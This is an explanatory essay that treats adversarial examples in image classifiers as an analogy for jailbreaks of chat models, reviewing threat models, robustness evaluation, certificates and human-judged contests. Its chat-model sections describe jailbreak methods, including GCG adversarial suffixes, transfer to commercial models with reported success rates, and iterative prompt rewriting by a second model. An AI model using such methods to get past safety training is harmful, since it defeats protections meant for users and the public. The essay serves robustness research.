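# Norm-bounded and unrestricted adversarial examples as an analogy for jailbreaks

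## What do "adversarial example" and "jailbreak" mean?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a chat model do what its developers trained it to refuse. In both cases, the attacker changes only the input, not the model. Most research on adversarial examples concerns image classifiers, and most of it lets the attacker change an existing image only by a small, measured amount. Other research lets the attacker use any image that people can clearly classify but the model gets wrong, even if it isn't close to an existing image. Researchers call such an image an unrestricted adversarial example.

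Jailbreaks seem to vary in a similar way. Some add a few odd words to the end of a request, and others rewrite the whole request. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked what it would mean for chat models if attacks on them followed the pattern of attacks on vision systems. The precedent worried them, since the best vision defenses were almost never used in practice, partly because they usually stopped only a narrowly defined kind of attack.

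### Image classifiers and small changes

An image classifier is a function from pictures to labels. A greyscale picture with n pixels is a list of n numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The classifier, a neural network, turns that list into one probability per label and outputs the label with the highest probability.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a picture, chose a wrong label, and ran an optimizer to find the smallest change that would produce that label. For every network and picture they tried, they found a change so slight that the altered picture was hard to tell from the original. Random changes are far less effective. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while optimized changes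 roughly a sixteenth as strong left none correctly classified. A common illustration, repeated in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), is a network that labels a picture of a panda correctly but gives a different label to a picture that looks identical.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that such tiny changes matter because their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight of average size m and adds up the products. An attacker who shifts every input by ε in the harmful direction changes the total by ε × m × n, and n is very large for a photograph. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. They changed the output of GoogLeNet, a large image network, with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that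 an 8-bit image file can record.

Researchers define "small" precisely with a norm, a rule that turns the difference between two pictures into a single number. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three widely used norms. A three-pixel picture, x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.90), is enough to show how they differ. Change A turns x into (0.23, 0.46, 0.90), and change B turns it into (0.20, 0.50, 0.40).

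| Norm | What it measures | Change A | Change B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ∞ | the largest change to any one pixel | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line distance, the root of the summed squares | √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 | 0.50 |
| ℓ0 | the number of pixels that differ | 2 | 1 |

A norm-bounded attack must keep its input within a fixed distance, called the budget and written ε, of a given starting input. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 permits change A and forbids change B, while an ℓ0 budget of 1 does the opposite, so a claim of robustness to "small changes" means little without a stated norm and budget. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) gives typical ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 for the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset and 8/255, or about 0.03, for the small color photographs of CIFAR-10.

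The budget rests on the assumption that a change that is small under the chosen measure does not alter what the picture shows, so it should not alter the label either (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). For tiny ε this is hard to dispute. But a change can also leave what the picture shows intact without being small under that measure, and Carlini and Wagner concede that no such measure matches human perception perfectly.

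### Chat models, refusal and jailbreaks

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, building the reply one token at a time. A chat application wraps the user's message in a fixed template, which puts the developer's instructions in front and special markers where each speaker's turn begins. The user can write anything inside the message, but *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) stresses that the user cannot change the markers or the earlier history of the conversation.

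A model trained only on internet text continues the text it is given and does not reliably follow instructions, let alone decline them. Developers therefore train it further on tasks phrased as instructions and on human ratings of its answers. Safety training is the part of this further training that teaches the model to turn down certain requests, and turning down a request is called refusal. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) uses the term "restricted behaviors" for whatever a model has learned to avoid in this way.

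In their definition of a jailbreak, the attacker takes a prompt P that asks for restricted behavior and submits a modified version, P′. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic response to the original P, and fails if the model refuses. A third label, "unclear", covers cases such as a model that is asked how to make a bomb and explains how to make a bath bomb.

One difference from vision is that a jailbroken model may answer competently, whereas a network that mislabels a panda has made a mistake. Wei and colleagues observe, only anecdotally, that jailbroken answers often look accurate. The attacker wants a capability that the model has and that safety training was supposed to block.

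A token-edit attack keeps the request fixed and searches for individual tokens to substitute, insert or append around it. For example, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), from Zou and colleagues, optimizes an adversarial suffix, a string added after the request to make the reply more likely to open with compliance. Free-form rewriting searches over whole prompts or conversations, keeping the attacker's goal but not the wording. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of filters against jailbreaks, describes systems in which a second language model writes a prompt, receives the target's reply and revises the prompt.

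### The parts of an attack

Any of these attacks has three parts: an action space, meaning the set of inputs the attacker may submit; a test of success; and a search procedure. Written as optimization problems, the vision case and the jailbreak case look much alike:

- Images: maximize L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.
- Prompts: maximize Pr[JUDGE(R, G) = True] over all token sequences P.

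In the first line, L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier f does worse on the correct label y. In the second line, which follows Wang and colleagues, R is the model's reply to P, G is the harmful goal, and JUDGE is whatever decides whether R meets G. The second line has no starting input and no ε. A suffix attack restores some limits, since only the suffix may vary, but with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 free positions there are still about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes.

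Two attacks can have the same action space but search it differently. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes two procedures with the same ℓ∞ budget. The fast gradient sign method calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the loss, then shifts every pixel in that direction by the full ε in one step. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and moves the picture back inside the budget whenever it strays. It is the stronger attack, though both are allowed the same set of pictures. Text attacks can also differ in search. GCG considers replacements at every suffix position in each round, while AutoPrompt, an older search, picks one position in advance. When Zou and colleagues tried to make the open model Vicuna output an exact target string, GCG succeeded in 88% of cases and AutoPrompt in 25%.

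The same search method can also be used with different sets of allowed changes. Jordan and colleagues ran projected gradient descent over bounded pixel noise, over rotations of up to 7.5 degrees, and over shifts of up to 3.2 pixels. The pictures it could reach were quite different in each case, because even a slight rotation can change many pixel values by a large amount.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that count as successful. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) takes the pictures that an image classifier labels correctly and counts how many the attack makes it mislabel. A chat model's reply has no correct label, so researchers have to choose another test of success. That choice can change the rate a good deal, so percentages from papers that use different tests are not directly comparable. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against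 Aligned Language Models* (2023) counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of about thirty strings, among them "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "illegal". By that rule, a nonsense reply is a success, and a fully compliant reply that mentions that the act is illegal is a failure. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues instead checked whether the reply contained a toxic word, and found a few replies in which the model produced the word and then took it back as a joke.

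### What the attacker knows

A threat model is a set of stated assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and may do. The action space covers what the attacker may do. The main distinction in what attackers know is between white-box attacks, where the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients (how the loss responds to each part of the input), and black-box attacks, where the attacker cannot see the model's internals.

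Some black-box attackers see the model's output probabilities, some see only its final answers, and some prepare the attack on another model and hope that it transfers. Zou and colleagues took the last approach. They optimized suffixes with white-box access to open models and then submitted them to commercial ones, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude. The rates for these 2023 models differ too much for any one of them to describe chat models in general.

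An adaptive attack is one that someone designs with knowledge of the defense it faces. Defensive distillation shows why this matters. The defense trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, and it cut the success of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner built three new attacks, one for each norm in the table above, and all three succeeded on every image they tried. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues later made the lesson a rule: an evaluation should assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, and results against attackers who do not know are worth very little. (Wei and colleagues use "adaptive" more loosely, for an attacker who picks the next prompt in light of the model's earlier replies.)

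### Adversarial training, failed attacks and proof

The standard defense in vision is adversarial training, which means attacking a model during training and teaching it the correct answers on the attacked inputs. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%. Mądry and colleagues framed adversarial training as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the outer one is to adjust the weights to keep that worst-case loss low. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried.

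If we could solve the inner problem exactly, a low worst-case loss would guarantee that no permitted change fools the network, but projected gradient descent only approximates the solution. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times around each of five pictures and always found similar loss values. This is decent evidence that nothing much worse is nearby, though they acknowledge that the search could have missed an isolated worse point.

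Failing to find an attack on a language model can be very weak evidence that none exists. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small, older model. They used brute force to build test cases in which some short input was certain to make the model output a particular rare token. Given the same search space, two published optimizers, ARCA and GBDA, found a solution in only 11.1% and 3.1% of cases. With ten times as many tokens, they still succeeded in only 30.6% and 9.5%. If the researchers had run only the optimizers, the model would have looked fairly robust. The researchers conjectured that a better optimizer would also break safety-trained chat models, and the GCG attack appeared the same year.

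Random testing is even weaker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

A certificate closes this gap for a limited set of inputs by proving that a system's decision is the same for every input in the set, including inputs no one has tried. When the set is everything within some distance of a given input, the certified radius is the largest distance for which the certificate holds. In the three-pixel example, a certified ℓ∞ radius of 0.04 around x would mean that the classifier's decision stays the same under change A and any other change of at most 0.04 per pixel. Change B lies outside that set, so the proof doesn't show whether it fools the classifier.

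## Why did vision research separate small perturbations from unrestricted inputs?

When perturbations are small, researchers can score a network without looking at the attacked pictures. Suppose an attack changes each photograph in a labeled test set by at most a small budget, ε. If changes this small leave the labels correct, a program can count the network's mistakes. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this label propagation. It works only for pictures very close to ones that someone has already labeled, and such pictures are a tiny fraction of all possible pictures. For any other picture, a person has to decide what it shows before anyone can tell whether the network got it wrong.

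Whether an image classifier's answer is right depends on its input. An attacker who swaps a photograph of a cat for one of a dog has not fooled a network that answers "dog". According to *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), researchers therefore needed a stand-in for "still the same picture", and a distance measured by a norm was convenient. The paper argues that jailbreaks have no comparable bound, because a harmful reply is harmful whatever prompt produced it.

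### What a small budget buys

A budget also lets researchers compare defenses by number. In their 2019 guide to evaluation, Carlini and colleagues give two common measures, where D is the chosen distance and the average runs over labeled test pictures (x, y):

- Worst-case loss: the average of max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε.
- Minimum distance: the average of min D(x, x′) over all x′ that the model gets wrong.

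Suppose a test set has three pictures, and the nearest picture to each that fools the network lies at a distance of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06, respectively. The average minimum distance is 0.03. With ε set to 0.03, an ideal attack fools the network on two of the three pictures, so the network's accuracy under attack is one in three. Another team can run the same test on its own network and compare the results.

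A stated budget also makes a claim refutable. If a paper claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, a single method that reliably fools the network within that distance refutes the claim. Carlini and colleagues add that an attack under a different norm may be worth publishing but does not break the defense, because the paper claimed nothing about that norm.

In practice the numbers have been less reliable than this suggests. Computing the exact worst case is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as networks grow, and the published numbers come from approximate searches. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defenses that Carlini, Wagner and Athalye showed to be less robust than first reported. Gilmer and colleagues also describe a warning sign called "hardness inversion", where a paper reports that a defense does better against a strictly more powerful attacker. Such a result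 must be wrong, because the more powerful attacker could always copy the weaker one.

The free labels are not always correct either. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that kept 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The previous best was 71%, and accuracy on unattacked pictures was close to 100%. They showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled their network. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of all attacked pictures no longer fit their original label, so people would score only about 90% on the same test. Their extrapolations for ever larger networks and training sets also level off near 90%. A benchmark that keeps the old labels therefore counts some reasonable answers as failures,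 even at a budget most of the field considers small.

### Which inputs can a real attacker submit?

Gilmer and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They found well over fifty papers in which the attacker is given a randomly chosen image and may change it by at most ε. Many of these papers presented this as a security problem, but almost none described an attacker who would have to obey these rules.

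"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" proposes starting from the attacker's situation, specifically who picks the starting input and what has to stay true of the result. These two criteria give five action spaces.

| Action space | Who picks the starting input? | What must hold of the submitted input? | Scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indistinguishable perturbation | not the attacker | a person cannot tell it from the original | none that they found compelling |
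| Content-preserving perturbation | not the attacker | it still shows the same content | pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | the attacker | a person would take it for a real input | advertisement that triggers a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | the attacker | it carries a certain content or function | spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | the attacker | nothing | unlocking a stolen phone |

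In the pay-per-view scenario, a pirate streams a boxing match to people who have not paid, and an automated system looks for copies of the broadcast. The pirate has to keep the match watchable but has no reason to hide changes to the video. Viewers want the stream to evade detection, so they will tolerate cropping, a large border or a recording of a television screen, all of which change nearly every pixel. Someone trying to get a compromising picture of a particular person past a filter has a similar task, except that the people who see it are neither allies nor opponents.

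In the voice assistant scenario, an attacker hides a command in a voicemail or a television advertisement, hoping that the device will unlock a door or buy something. The sound must not make a listener suspicious, but it needn't resemble any particular recording. Gilmer and colleagues admit that the example assumes someone is in the room listening and the device doesn't confirm the command aloud. If nobody is listening, the attacker can play any noise that works. Gilmer and colleagues give a similar case with faces, where a group of banned people tries to get one member past cameras and guards. The group can send any member, in any disguise that looks like an ordinary uncovered face.

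Spammers and malware authors care more about the payload than about appearance. A spam image has to deliver its advertisement, and a malicious program has to run. Spammers often build their images from scratch, so there is no original to measure distance from. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone has even fewer constraints and can show its camera anything that can physically be made.

They could not find a convincing scenario that required indistinguishable changes, which are the closest match to the usual rules. An attacker may well prefer a subtle change because it is easier to deny or takes longer to discover. But if no subtle change works, the attacker can make a bigger one or start from another picture. Even if some scenario did require invisibility, a norm would measure it badly, since even shifting the whole picture by one pixel is usually a large change under every norm.

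Raising ε does not solve the problem. Gilmer and colleagues repainted only the backgrounds of handwritten digits, leaving the digits readable. The resulting images fooled a network every time, although nobody had broken that network within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. A budget large enough to allow those images would also allow images of other digits, so the original label would no longer be correct for every allowed image.

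Real attackers also have easier options. A popular example in the literature was a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. A car has to cope with missing signs anyway, since signs blow down in storms.

Their simplest alternative is the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered pictures until the network gets one wrong. Every defense they surveyed misclassified some ordinary pictures, so all of them were open to this attack. Many misclassified more than an undefended network did, which made them easier to attack this way. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog, had been doing much the same for fun with objects such as a granola bar and a traffic cone.

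Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this. He argues in the paper that the number of mistakes matters less than whether an attacker can easily find one, repeat it at will and reuse it against other models. Optimized perturbations do well on all three counts. Whether a defense is worth some lost accuracy then depends on how often an attacker is present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended network was the better choice only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

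### Necessary but not sufficient

Carlini and colleagues, who again include Goodfellow, accept most of this criticism. They call the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited" and agree that robustness within it does not imply robustness to more realistic attackers. They defend it because a network that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too.

The reasoning is easiest to see with sets. Let B be all the pictures within the budget of x, and let A be all the pictures that a real attacker could submit. If A contains B, then

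max of L over A ≥ max of L over B,

because a search over more pictures can't end with a lower maximum. A mistake inside B is thus available to the real attacker. A network with no mistakes inside B may still make plenty in the rest of A.

The argument depends on A containing B, which is not always true. For example, a thief who holds a mask up to a phone cannot set every pixel of the camera's image to within 1/255. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers tend to assume direct control over a model's input features, and that this control can be hard to achieve in malware detection or language modeling. That is presumably why they write "almost certainly". Containment is a much safer assumption when someone uploads an image file, because that person controls the pixels.

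The two papers disagree mainly about whether the small problem deserves so much effort, and less about the logic. Gilmer and colleagues worry that a defense can improve on B while getting worse elsewhere, as the test set attack shows. Carlini and colleagues reply, in effect, that principled work can start from a well-defined problem. Several years later, Rando and colleagues describe robustness within the budget as a necessary but not sufficient condition that at least made quantitative comparison possible. They also report that the problem remains largely unsolved, which is a poor sign for harder ones.

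### The bird-or-bicycle contest

If unrestricted inputs are what matters, researchers need a way to score them. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest with human judges. Its aim was a classifier that never makes a confident mistake on any input that people find clear.

Brown and Olsson (2018) announced a contest on September 13, 2018, in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, and chose a deliberately easy task for it, telling birds from bicycles. People can do this for nearly any picture, and ordinary networks already reached perfect accuracy on a normal test set, though the task still required machine learning. The dataset includes only pictures that every human labeler called obviously a bird or obviously a bicycle, which would exclude, for example, a bird riding a bicycle.

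A defender submits a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". The model may abstain on every adversarial picture, but it must correctly label at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures, because a model that always abstained would be useless. Attackers get the model's code and weights and may submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle, including photographs they take themselves, 3D renderings, composites and the output of image generators. Gilmer and colleagues call this a content-constrained action space.

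An attack succeeds if all the human judges agree on what the picture shows and the model confidently gives the other answer. One such picture is enough to break the defense. Half of the prize pool would go to the first defense to survive for 90 days after the organizers put prize money on it, and the other half would go to attackers. The proposal did not specify the size of the pool.

The human judges made the contest possible, but they also slowed it down. Each team could submit at most ten attacks a day, because people had to check them, and defenders could appeal a label. By contrast, projected gradient descent can try thousands of images within a perturbation budget without human review. Even a winning defense would have had only a record of surviving the attacks people thought of in 90 days, not a certificate of robustness.

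### The warm-up, and what became of the contest

Before the contest, the organizers ran a warm-up with fixed attacks. They used 1,000 ℓ∞ examples found with SPSA, 1,000 rotated and shifted pictures (the "spatial" attack), and 100 ℓ2 examples from the Boundary attack. SPSA is a search method that works without the model's gradients. The leaderboard in the contest's official repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, lists accuracy at 80% coverage, so the model may abstain on the other 20% of pictures.

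| Defense | Date | Clean | Common corruptions | Spatial | SPSA (ℓ∞) | Boundary (ℓ2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN (Qin and Uesato) | Dec 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRADESv2 (Zhang and Li) | Jan 2019 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Keras ResNet, undefended | Sep 2018 | 100% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| PyTorch ResNet | Oct 2018 | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |

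Google Brain supplied the two ResNets as baselines. The Keras network handled rotations and shifts fairly well but collapsed under optimized pixel changes, while the best submission got everything right. That is progress on this easy task, but none of the attacks was unrestricted. Brown and colleagues had warned that many entries would withstand the fixed attacks but fail against others, and they intended the open contest to expose those failures.

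The open contest appears never to have started. According to the repository's status line, Qin and colleagues have claimed a solution to the warm-up, and the organizers are checking it and "preparing to launch" the full version. A copy in a software index, Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, dates this line to April 2020 and the last change to the repository to September 17, 2020. Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a listing updated in December 2025, gives the same date for the last change. I infer that the contest never started from this inactivity, not from a cancellation notice, but a contest that published new defenses and attacks every few weeks would have left traces in the repository. It seems that nobody ever tested the perfect warm-up score against people who could submit any picture of a bird or bicycle.

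### An unrestricted competition with starting pictures

*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a narrower competition that did take place. Teams attacked classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and about a hundred teams made 3,007 submissions. The organizers set no limit on the size of the changes, but they supplied the 15,000 starting photographs, all of which the target models classified correctly, and divided them equally among three stages.

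In the first two stages, software scored each attack by multiplying its success rate by a measure of how natural the set of images looked and a measure of how close each image stayed to its original. The organizers included closeness mainly to stop contestants from submitting pictures found online, which would resemble the test set attack. In the final stage, five human annotators compared each successful image with its original, voted on whether the meaning had changed, and graded the quality. An image whose meaning had changed scored zero. An attack that succeeded on all 5,000 images would thus have needed 25,000 votes on meaning and 25,000 quality grades.

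Human scoring changed the ranking. The team GoodAdv had the lowest success rates of the final top five in both automated stages (46% and 76%), but came second overall because its images looked good. DemiguiseWoo, which had fooled the models with 93% of its images in the first stage, finished third.

The winner, AdvRandom, searched for the smallest ℓ∞ change that would fool the target, trying budgets from 4/255 up to 64/255 and stopping at the first that seemed sufficient. A norm-based method therefore won a competition meant to move away from norms. The starting picture was fixed and judges marked down visible damage, so a small pixel change was a sensible way to score well even though the rules didn't require one. The result does not show what attackers would do if they could choose their own pictures.

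### Do people notice the changes?

Many later attacks drop the norm but still claim that people will not notice anything. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, turned that claim into a definition and tested it. They start from a picture x that has one correct label and that the model classifies correctly. A changed version x′, made by a method that no pixel norm limits, is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

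- People most often give x′ the same label as x.
- The model gives x′ a different label.
- On average, people's ratings of whether x′ looks modified differ from their ratings of real pictures by at most a tolerance Δ.

This definition is much narrower than the one Brown and colleagues had in mind. A bird rendered from scratch has no original image x, so Fazlija and colleagues exclude it for simplicity. An obviously edited picture of a bicycle fails the third condition. Both images would have counted in the bird-or-bicycle contest. The broader definition better fits attackers such as the spammer.

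For the test, 346 participants each rated 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 attacked ones on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). They were split into six groups, and each group saw images from a different attack. Three of the attacks change colors, and three use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. All six targeted a network that had been adversarially trained against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255.

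| Attack | Kind | Success against the network | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SemanticAdv | color | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | color | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | color | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | diffusion | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | diffusion | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test to check whether two sets of pictures looked alike. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because it may fail to find a difference only because the study was too small. An equivalence test starts from the hypothesis that the average ratings differ by more than a set margin, here 0.2, and the sets count as alike only if the data reject it. The data didn't reject it for any of the six attacks. The smallest gap, for AdvPP, was 1.1 points, more than five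 times the margin. AdvPP also fooled the network least often, while Natural Color Fool, the most successful attack, produced the pictures that people found most obviously edited.

The study probably overstates how noticeable the changes would be in ordinary use. Participants had read about common kinds of editing, had passed a check in which they picked out edited pictures, and knew to look for more. The target network was adversarially trained, which may also have forced the attacks to make cruder changes than a weaker network would have required. Viewers can also notice an edit and still understand the picture. The pirate's audience would happily watch a boxing match in strange colors, although a guard at a door might stop someone with a strangely colored face.

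A study of this kind costs about £215 per attack, so the researchers also tried cheaper judges. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, cost about $5 for a full set. It rated 89% to 95% of the pictures from four of the attacks as modified, but only 61% of those from ACA and 29% of those from AdvPP. Standard automated measures of image quality did worse, together ranking Natural Color Fool first.

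## Did robustness to small perturbations carry over to other changes in images?

Vision researchers have tested whether networks trained on small changes also fail less often than undefended ones on several kinds of change outside the training budget. If so, the training would help even against attackers who ignore that budget. The results vary a good deal by kind of change.

### Rotations and shifts

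In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They tested each picture at all 775 combinations of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, and counted it as correct only if the network classified every version correctly. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training against ℓ∞ changes, and "worst-of-10" training, which trains on whichever of ten randomly rotated and shifted copies of each picture has the highest loss.

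| Dataset | Training | Unaltered | One random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| MNIST | worst-of-10 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | worst-of-10 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |

On MNIST, ℓ∞ training made the network much worse at handling rotations and shifts. Shifts seem to account for most of the damage. Under shifts alone, the ordinary network kept 89.8% accuracy and the ℓ∞-trained one 34.1%, while under rotations alone both kept a little over 70%. On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training raised accuracy on rotated and shifted pictures by about three points but lowered it on unaltered pictures by twelve. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of robustness are largely independent, and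 when they combined the two attacks, the losses in accuracy roughly added up. They did not test an ℓ∞-trained network on ImageNet. Networks can learn to handle rotations and shifts if the training includes them, as the worst-of-10 rows show.

The standard search method did not carry over to rotations and shifts either. Projected gradient descent, run for 200 steps over the angle and the shifts, left the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 62.7% accuracy. Ten random tries left it with 20.1%, and the full grid with 2.8%, so testing with gradient search alone would have made the network look far more robust than it was. Gradient search works well on pixel changes, but the loss over angles and shifts has many low peaks where the search gets stuck.

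### Pictures made from scratch

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), Song, Kushman and colleagues generated pictures from scratch instead of altering existing ones, as rotation does. They trained a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers and a chosen digit into a picture of that digit. Their attack keeps the digit fixed and adjusts the random numbers until the target classifier mislabels the picture. One term in the objective keeps the numbers near a random starting point, so that the attack doesn't produce the same picture every time. Another favors pictures that a second classifier still labels as the intended digit.

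Song and colleagues tested their attack on two MNIST classifiers with certificates for pixel changes of up to 0.1. The certificates guaranteed that such changes could fool the first classifier on at most 35.0% of ordinary digits and the second on at most 5.8%. Song and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures per digit for each classifier and asked five people to label each one, taking the majority vote. They reported success rates of 86.6% against the first classifier and 88.8% against the second.

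The test included only generated pictures that fooled their classifier, so 88.8% is the share of those pictures that people recognized as the intended digit, not the classifier's error rate on all generated digits. It measures how good the generator was, and it varied from 57% for ones to 96% for eights. Still, an attacker may need only one clear digit that fools the classifier, and the test produced thousands.

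An attacker could also have fooled these classifiers by allowing larger pixel changes. Projected gradient descent needed ε = 0.31 to reach a similar success rate, 86.0%, against the first classifier, but the resulting images were easier to tell from real ones. People shown an attacked picture next to a real one picked out the attacked picture 92.9% of the time when it came from the pixel attack and 76.8% of the time when it was generated, where guessing would give 50%.

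Adversarial training did no better than certification. The best published pixel attack fooled Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network 10.4% of the time, while the generated pictures fooled it 85.2% of the time. Song and colleagues then tested the pictures that had fooled this network on other classifiers. Most of the pictures failed to fool them, but the certified classifiers lost more accuracy than an undefended network with the same architecture as Mądry's. The undefended network got 95.1% of the pictures right. The two certified classifiers got 77.1% and 84.3%, although both scored above 95% on ordinary digits.

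Song and colleagues say that they did not break the certified defense, since its proof covers small changes to existing pictures and they used a different threat model.

### Certificates on wrong answers

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) tried to make classifiers give a picture the wrong label and also certify that label as robust. Their main target was randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote. The more one-sided the vote, the larger the certified radius (a later section gives the formula). An attacker who wants a certificate for a wrong label therefore needs a picture whose noisy copies nearly all get that same wrong label.

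For an altered picture to get a wrong label with a large certified radius, it has to lie well away from the original. The "Shadow Attack" drops the norm limit and instead penalizes three things that people tend to notice: rough texture, a shift in the average color, and changes that differ between the red, green and blue channels. The resulting changes are mostly smooth lightening and darkening, which can be large in ℓ2 distance and still look natural. In one example, the classifier labels an altered picture of a black swan "hook", with a large certified radius.

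On CIFAR-10, the attacked pictures got larger radii on average than real pictures at all four noise levels tested (0.65 against 0.47 at the second-highest, for instance). On ImageNet, the averages were about equal at the lowest noise level, and the attacked pictures got clearly smaller radii at the two higher levels (0.38 against 0.61, and 0.64 against 1.04), contrary to the paper's claim that their radii were larger throughout.

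They also attacked CROWN-IBP, a method that certifies robustness to ℓ∞ changes by calculating how far an error can grow from layer to layer. For nine small CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, about 33% of attacked pictures received a wrong label with a certificate, while only about 28% of ordinary pictures received the right label with one. A system that accepted only certified answers would therefore have accepted wrong labels on attacked pictures more often than right labels on ordinary ones.

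None of this refutes the theorem behind the certificates. If a classifier f receives a picture z and issues a radius r, the certificate states that

f(z′) = f(z) for every z′ with ‖z′ − z‖ ≤ r.

This statement doesn't include the true label of z. To refute it, an attacker would need a picture within r of z that gets a different label, and the Shadow Attack doesn't produce one. In another example from the paper, an original picture has a radius of 0.13, and the altered version, which the classifier mislabels, has a radius of 0.24. If the classifier labeled the original correctly, the two pictures must be more than 0.37 apart, because otherwise some picture would lie within both radii and would need to have both labels at once. Both certificates are true, and the attacker has moved from one certified region to another.

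The confusion comes from how researchers report certificates. In a benchmark, the ball surrounds a clean test picture with a known label, so if the model labels the picture correctly, a certificate rules out every small attack on it. In use, the ball surrounds whatever someone has submitted, so the certificate shows that small changes to the submission would not alter the answer, but not that the answer is right. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) makes the same point and adds that certificates can help an attacker, who can skip the pictures inside the certified radius because none of them changes the label. An attack that used this information found the smallest successful changes 74% more often than comparable attacks.

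### Attacks that the training left out

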